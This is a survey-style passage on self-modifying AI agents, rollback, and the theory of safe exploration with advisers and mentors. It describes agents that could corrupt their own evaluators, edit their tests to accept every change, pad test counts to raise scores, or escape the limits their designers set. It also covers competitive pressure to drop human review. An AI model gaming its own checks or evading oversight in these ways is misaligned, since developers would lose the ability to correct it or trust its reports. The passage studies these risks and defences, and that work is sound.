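The success-story algorithm also credited a change with everything that followed it. Schmidhuber (2011) called it "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered" in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*. The newer system applies the idea to trial copies instead of a single learner, so a bad branch need not interrupt a good one.

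### HyperAgents: editing the way the system edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at changing itself. This is plausible for coding tasks, but a robot that cleans better does not necessarily write better code. HyperAgents therefore puts two agents in one program, one that does the task and one that edits the program. The editing agent can also rewrite itself.

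It can change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and general organisation of both agents. It also decides what to change, which replaces the fixed step that turned logs into proposals. The evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues say these limits are meant to keep the system safe, prevent cheating and allow fair comparison between runs.

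They tested the system on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score over five runs, on tasks the agents had not seen during the search.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| HyperAgents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
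| HyperAgents with a fixed editing agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored 0 on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. HyperAgents was not significantly better than the version adapted by hand, but it did not need manual adaptation.

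In the runs without an archive, each new version replaced the last one even if it was worse. Results varied widely. The 95% interval for the median on paper review ran from 0 to 0.56, so at least one run must have done fairly well. A system that cannot return to an earlier version can still succeed, but its success depends much more on avoiding early mistakes.

The editing agent's improvements carried over to new work. After training on tasks involving papers and robots, it had 50 rounds to produce a program that graded solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Starting with a simple task agent, it achieved a median gain of 0.62, compared with 0 for the original editing agent. The advantage was smaller in a run of 200 rounds in which the editing agents could also improve themselves. The transferred system scored 0.64 and one that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that could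 be due to chance.

If useful changes to a system's editing procedure carry over, harmful ones probably can too. HyperAgents has limited protection against them. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a comparison of self-modifying agents, reports that HyperAgents' initial checks cover little more than whether the code has valid syntax, and that the system does not require new versions to score as well as their parents. A change to the editing procedure takes effect the next time the system edits itself.

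The formula for choosing parents lowers an agent's weight only when it produces children that work. An agent with a high score and a broken editing procedure may produce none, so its weight does not fall however often the system chooses it. The system may waste many rounds on this agent, although it can still choose others.

Some of the behaviors HyperAgents developed help it recover from mistakes. One agent began to keep notes on earlier versions. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. In its notes, the agent attributed this to an overcorrection in version 65 and proposed stricter criteria for rejecting papers.

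*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a more recent extension that predicts an edit's effect before any test. The agent can revise the edit based on the prediction, and the evaluator then tests the new version as usual. Earlier versions remain available as parents, so an inaccurate prediction doesn't commit the system to a branch.

### When the evaluator limits progress

A cleaning robot that gets full marks in all ten of its test flats cannot raise its score any further, even if it would do badly elsewhere. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Cambridge, argue in a July 2026 essay that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. When they ran long searches with a fixed evaluator, progress stalled because the strongest agents all looked about the same.

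Letting a system improve its own evaluator could remove the limit that a fixed evaluator imposes, but it could also let the standard drift. The Red Queen Gödel Machine allows changes to the evaluator only at set checkpoints, where it compares the current evaluator with new ones on a fixed set of examples with known answers. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on a cautious estimate of accuracy, and a tie leaves the current one in place.

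After an evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that the old evaluator gave. Otherwise, a mistake by an early evaluator could keep influencing the search after that evaluator was gone. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a comparison run, the new evaluator barely changed the ranking.

Retesting the agents takes a lot of compute, so the checkpoints get further apart. If they come after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on, a run of 1,000 tests has ten checkpoints. Even if the system replaced the evaluator and repeated every earlier test at every checkpoint, it would run only 1,023 repeat tests in total, compared with about 500,000 if it did this after every test.

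Most chances to replace the evaluator therefore come early, when the search has produced few challengers. A bad evaluator installed early doesn't last long, because the next checkpoint comes soon, but one installed after 512 tests would remain in use for the rest of the run.

The approach worked best on writing research papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by the new system's writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer developed with a fixed evaluator at similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the other three also accepted more of its papers. On mathematical proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, but wrote fewer fully correct proofs. Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short searches.

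On coding tasks, about nine in ten accepted edits changed code that the coding agent shared with its reviewer. A single edit can therefore improve or damage both, which saves work but weakens the separation between writing and judging code. The system freezes the evaluator in use until the next checkpoint, so a bad edit can't damage it before then. The fixed examples may reveal a damaged replacement if they happen to test for the fault.

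### A hobbyist's separate installer

*The Prime and the Lab* (lispmeister, 2026) sets out a plan for Loom, a hobbyist's small system that separates editing code from installing it. In the plan, the working agent proposes a change to its own code but cannot install it. A separate program, the supervisor, builds the changed version in a disposable virtual machine, where the working agent tests it. The supervisor then installs or deletes the new version, and it keeps every installed version.

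The supervisor only carries out the working agent's decision. The agent can edit its own tests, and lispmeister warns that it could change them to accept everything. The proposed remedies are human review and, eventually, a fixed set of tests.

*It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026), the hobbyist's own account, reports that Loom installed one of its first 17 autonomous changes. That change made two internal functions accessible to tests and added 63 lines of tests for them. It passed all 236 tests and a review by a language model. Loom also rewards a higher number of tests, so an agent could raise its score by adding tests that always pass.

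### What rollback can restore

Rollback works well for anything that engineers can save as a file, including a system's code, weights and memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine saves only code because its language model never changes. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will also retrain the model, and each version would then need its own copy of the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing 80 versions would take about 11 terabytes, which is easy for a laboratory but probably too much for a household robot.

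Engineers have to restore code and memory together, because an agent's old code may rely on a fake test log left in memory just as the new code did. But if they erase the whole memory, they also lose useful lessons, such as the note about version 65, and the agent may repeat the mistake. They can instead keep a record of failed changes outside the agent and check it before giving any of it back.

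People rolling back a system need to know how far back to go. If they have a test that reveals the fault, and every version from the bad edit onward fails it, they can test the middle version and then keep halving the range that contains the edit. For a line of 80 versions, this takes about seven tests. Without such a test, they may restore a version that already has the fault.

Rollback cannot reverse what a system has done to the outside world. Restoring an agent does not unsend a message that someone has read or delete private data that others have copied. Money the agent has sent may come back only if the recipient returns it, and a program it has started on another computer keeps running. Engineers can take further steps in each case, such as apologizing or changing a password, but these may not repair the harm.

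The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments carried little risk of this kind because the agents worked in sandboxes with limited network access and the researchers did not use them for real software development. Still, the money spent testing unsuccessful versions could not be recovered, and the sandbox breaches of 2026 show that isolation can fail. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, changes its own tools while it works on a task. This saves time but leaves less opportunity to test a tool before the agent uses it.

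A corrupted evaluator can undermine rollback because it may never report a fault. It may also give faulty versions the highest scores, so the system keeps building on them. Sound versions may remain in the archive with low scores. To recover, engineers must restore the evaluator, delete the scores it gave and retest the versions. For this they need examples with known answers that the system could not change, which they should set aside before the first self-modification.

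## What restriction costs in knowledge, speed and capability

A system that is not allowed to act on the outside world also cannot learn from acting there. A robot vacuum cleaner that has never driven on wet bathroom tiles cannot work out by computation alone how far it will slide on them. The restricted system cannot discover by trial which outside actions are traps, so that knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

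Engineers can program the robot with an estimate of the wet tiles' friction, but the estimate may be wrong. They can supply recordings from other robots, which help only if those robots drove on wet tiles. A simulator uses whatever friction value its programmers entered. A person can also steer the robot past the tiles, but this takes the person's time.

### What an adviser can teach

Regret is the gap between an agent's expected utility and that of the best policy. Suppose the best policy for a flat would earn the robot an average of 0.80 points per step, and the robot earns 0.74 while it learns. Its regret is 0.06 points per step, or about 6 points in total if it plans about 100 steps ahead (a γ of 0.99). If a good learner avoids traps, its regret per step shrinks towards zero as its planning horizon grows, because it spends a smaller share of its time learning.

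In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy lets the agent hand any step to an adviser, who acts in its place. The agent then observes what the adviser did and what happened. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which is a guess about both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It proceeds like this:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
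2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not discarded. If the adviser might take this action under every one of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates the step.
3. It updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

A critic of random draws pointed out that an agent that gives a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial would start a war in about 5% of its intervals. The check in step 2 prevents this as long as the agent keeps a hypothesis under which the adviser would never start a war.

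The check also deals with the two-environment trap from the first section. Suppose one of two doors leads to the stairs, and the robot does not know which. It plans to go left, but under one hypothesis the adviser would never go left, so the robot lets the adviser choose. If the adviser goes left, the robot can discard that hypothesis and use the left door on its own from then on.

The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have some minimum chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. Without that minimum chance, it could keep the robot safely in the hall forever, and the robot would learn nothing about the doors. If the minimum chance is 10%, the robot may have to delegate about ten times before it sees the best action. The adviser doesn't have to be skilled, and in an environment without traps even one that acts at random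 meets both requirements.

Kosoy proves that regret per step is then at most a constant times (1−γ)^(1/4). With high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than the fourth root of the planning horizon. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the limit on regret per step falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations grows at most about tenfold. The agent therefore needs its adviser for a smaller share of its steps as the horizon grows.

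However, the constant is very large. With ten hypotheses, four possible actions and an adviser that has a 10% chance of choosing the best one, the horizon must reach about 320 billion steps before the limit falls to 0.1 points per step, even if ordinary mistakes lose no points and a factor that Kosoy leaves unspecified equals 1. At one step per second, that is about 10,000 years. A real agent might learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem does not show that it would.

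The agent can also discard the true hypothesis after a run of misleading observations, and its check may then approve a trap. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, the chance of this is at most about 1%. A lower threshold reduces the risk but makes the agent delegate more often. The theorem also requires the true environment to be on the list, and it covers only environments with finitely many states. Engineers must choose the threshold and the interval length in advance to suit a particular γ.

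### Why thorough explorers end up in traps

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that explore without an adviser and cannot rule out any environment that a computer could simulate. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This standard is lenient because even a vacuum cleaner lying broken at the bottom of the stairs meets it if it does as well as is still possible from there.

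Even so, they prove that an agent that meets this standard will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent is one that can no longer bring about its own destruction, which for an agent in the real world would also mean losing many other abilities. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever.

Suppose a robot gives up trying to climb onto a wobbly table after 50 failures. Everything it has seen so far is consistent with an environment that would give it the maximum reward forever after the 51st try. To do well in every possible environment, the robot has to try again, and the same argument applies after each failure. If each try has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, it has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries and zero chance of surviving an unlimited number.

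The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen. It doesn't apply to an agent that is willing to stop exploring, but such an agent may miss something valuable. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent has two actions, and the safe one always earns half a point. The other earns nothing until some unknown step and a full point from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is an even chance that it will never earn anything.

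With a γ of 0.9, an agent that maximises expected utility should try the uncertain action early, since one try at the first step raises its expected average from 0.5 to about 0.59 points per step. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever yield points. Another try is worth at most 0.46 points per step, so the agent sticks with the safe action and never finds out, even if the uncertain action starts to yield points at step 101.

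As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells, where an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed about 6.7% of its steps to the mentor. The result shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, but this mentor had perfect knowledge of the dangers, which a human adviser in a new environment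 would not have.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, whose parents try to arrange their surroundings so that they can explore safely and recover from mistakes. Engineers can similarly put a gate across the stairs for a robot that is still learning. The robot can then learn how its wheels slip without risking a fall, but it learns nothing about stairs.

### An agent that plans for the worst

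Mentee explores safely, but it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own and its model is wrong. The more careful agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover more than a fixed share, β, of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among those models.

In the section on GOLEM, one predictor gave a fast cleaning program an expected score of 0.96, and a predictor that took braking into account gave it 0.38. Both gave the slow program 0.80. An agent that keeps both predictors as models chooses the slow program because its worst case is better. But suppose the agent assigns 97% probability to the first model and 3% to the braking model. If β is 0.95, it keeps only the first model and chooses the fast program. It needs a β of at least 0.97 to keep the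 braking model too.

The agent also has a mentor. It hands a step over to the mentor if every option has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor would do better by more than a random margin under a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, such as a fall down the stairs, even if its engineers never described or thought of that event. One of the agent's possible models matches the true environment until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Observations before the event therefore cannot count against this model. As long as the agent keeps the model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks its mentor.

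The probability that the agent ever causes the event without its mentor is at most (1−β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the model that predicts zero reward. If w is 0.001, β must be at least 0.99999 to guarantee a risk of no more than 1%. With β at 0.99, the formula gives a limit of 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

Like Hibbard's learner, the agent could begin by watching, with the mentor taking every action at first. This could make the agent safer later, because it gives more weight to the true model and its pessimistic counterpart as it rules out others. Under the formula, if w rises to 0.05, a β of 0.9995 is enough.

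The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent's possible models include the true environment and the mentor's real policy.
- A program can recognise the event from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory.
- The true rewards always stay above some small positive amount.

The agent is safe from a catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause it either. The mentor must be unlikely to enter a dangerous situation by accident, but does not have to recognise every danger.

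A first edit to the agent's own code could also count as a new event, if the edit appears in the agent's history. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave such an edit to its mentor. This would be useful early on, but it could block good edits of a kind the mentor had never made. The proof applies only while the agent follows its original rule, so it no longer applies after an edit that changes the rule.

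Restriction mainly limits how well the agent is guaranteed to perform. Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that the agent will eventually do at least as well as its mentor, and they don't say how long this will take. They show that it can do better in a simple case where heads earns 1 point, tails earns half a point, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

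For harder tasks, they argue informally that people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, so an agent that is 99% pessimistic could exploit those patterns and outperform a human mentor. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and 99% pessimism may be too little for the safety guarantee. They also cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The exact agent is practical only when its set of possible models is very simple.

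### Learning on the job

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) argue in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* that designers cannot fully describe a rich and changing environment, so they should write only a small "seed" program and let the system learn the rest as it operates. Similarly, nobody can prove how a program will perform in an environment that nobody can fully describe. Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, co-wrote the paper.

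The AERA architecture builds models of its surroundings and of its own operation. As it runs, it continually adds components and removes those that perform poorly. It learns and plans at the same time, because a system that stopped to learn would fall behind events. The mission its designers give it and the available computing resources limit what it does. It may not rewrite the part that manages its motivations, since it could then escape the limits its designers set.

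This freedom makes the system harder to control. Nivel and colleagues write that outside operators cannot control it directly and can only give it indirect instructions, which it evaluates using its own knowledge, as a person would. If an early mistake distorts that knowledge, it may also distort how the system understands a correction.

A prototype was demonstrated in two experiments, each based on conversations between two of its developers. In the first, one developer asked the other to pick up and move objects such as a blue cube. The prototype watched about 17 turns of conversation over about two and a half minutes, and then took either role without errors. It had learned to point while saying "there" and to use "it" for an object already mentioned.

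The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied. After about 20 hours of watching, the prototype could ask or answer the questions. Nivel and colleagues report no mistakes, although the prototype seemed to take turns slightly more slowly than people usually do. It also interrupted to keep the interview within its time limit.

The prototype's performance was impressive for a system that started from a small seed, but it is poor evidence against restricting early action. In both experiments, the prototype took part only after watching until it could predict all the main types of event, much like Hibbard's two stages. The conversations also had no traps, so the experiments could not show whether learning while acting avoids permanent mistakes.

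Later work from the same line of research relies less on trying things out in the world. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) proposes a system that works out the consequences of an action internally and rejects bad ideas before acting on them. Its reasoning should also preserve safety limits, such as staying out of a forbidden part of a factory, when it combines smaller plans into larger ones. The paper is a short outline without experiments.

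Keeping a system fixed has a real cost. If a factory system cannot learn after engineers install it, the factory has to pay to retrain it, and perhaps stop production, whenever its products change.

### Which mistakes small steps contain

Small changes limit the damage when their effects are gradual and the system measures them. In the GOLEM example, the robot needed 2 cm to stop at its usual speed, and its edge sensor detected the stairs 5 cm ahead. If the robot raises its speed in steps of 10% of the original, its stopping distance grows to 2.4, 2.9, 3.4, 3.9 and then 4.5 cm. If it measures this distance, it can detect that only 0.5 cm of room is left. The next step would bring the distance to 5.1 cm and send the robot over the edge.

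If the robot records only whether it fell, the same small steps give no warning, because the first five changes look like complete successes and the sixth makes it fall.

Some small edits also have large effects straight away. A robot could lose its ability to learn by deleting one line of code. A system that removes poorly performing components might delete a stair detector that has given only false alarms in a flat without stairs, and the loss would show only after the robot moved to a flat with stairs. Protecting the system's motivations would not prevent either mistake. Small steps therefore work best alongside a backup and a test of rarely used abilities.

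### Delays, repeated work and human review

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the risk it removes and on how much the system's users care about the future. Suppose acting immediately carries a 10% risk of losing everything, and a period of learning would remove that risk. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the learning period is worthwhile for at most 10 steps, compared with about 1,050 steps when γ is 0.9999. A developer who cares mostly about this year's results will therefore cut the learning period short, even if they agree about the danger.

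Trials can take much longer than this. One method in the section on acceptance tests needed about 2,800 tasks to compare two cleaning programs for a first edit. Both programs have to attempt each task, so the comparison takes 5,600 cleaning runs. If each run takes an hour, one robot would need about 233 days. A hundred robots could finish in 56 hours, but this would require buying the robots and finding a hundred flats. Software developers can run trials in parallel more easily, though they still pay for the computing.

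Human review takes up a growing share of development time as AI systems get faster. Suppose an AI system spends nine hours writing and testing a change, and a person spends one hour reviewing it. Dropping the review would shorten the cycle by only a tenth. If the system becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, and the cycle takes about an hour and five minutes. Dropping the review would then make development about 12 times faster, so the developer has a much stronger reason to drop it.

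### Do people speed up AI research or slow it down?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue partly from the history of the field that people and AI systems would make faster progress together. Human researchers made important advances, such as training language models on human feedback, only after a lot of work and many dead ends. People and AI systems are good at different things, so together they should find the next advance sooner. People can also change direction at each step if the research is heading somewhere harmful.

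One proposal is for developers to train AI systems specifically to collaborate on research. AI coding improved after developers put a lot of effort into it, and the proposal's proponents expect the same for skills such as choosing problems and designing experiments. They propose new benchmarks to measure these skills. The aim is better research, not just more automatically written papers.

Weston and Foerster present no measurements comparing collaboration with autonomous research. Their argument may also hold only for a limited time, since they expect AI systems to outpace people in more and more areas. Once a system can do every part of the research better and faster than people, a person may still make the work safer but is unlikely to speed it up. Anthropic's evidence that its researchers are losing their advantage in judgement suggests that the period in which people speed up research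 could be short.

The argument from competition is that developers will drop any safeguard that slows them down, because doing so gives them a lead while others share the risk. Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep a slow safeguard. If only one drops it, that company gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. Each company that drops it adds a 5% risk of a disaster in which each company would lose 100 points. The table shows the first company's expected result.

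| First company | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the safeguard | 0 | −15 |
| Drops it | +5 | about −10 |

The first company does better by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both drop it and lose about 10 points each, although both would have preferred that neither drop it.

The outcome depends on how much each company would lose in a disaster. If each would lose 300 points, both would do better to keep the safeguard. But they also have to agree about the risk. A company that believed its own share of the risk was 1% instead of 5% would expect to gain 7 points by dropping the safeguard while its rival kept it. The least worried developer may therefore put pressure on all the others.

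If Weston and Foerster are right that people speed up research, companies have a competitive reason to keep them involved. Developers could test whether people help by giving similar research problems to autonomous systems and to teams of people and AI, then comparing the time taken and the quality of the results. They would need to repeat the comparison as AI systems improve, because any advantage for the mixed teams could disappear.

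If safeguards slow research, a company could gain a lead by dropping them. A rule that binds every competitor removes that advantage, provided someone can check compliance. Developers can also make safeguards quicker and less expensive to use. A company saves little by deleting its backups but may save a great deal of time by ending line-by-line human review, so competition is more likely to remove human review than backups, even where review is the only check that would catch a change in the system's goals.
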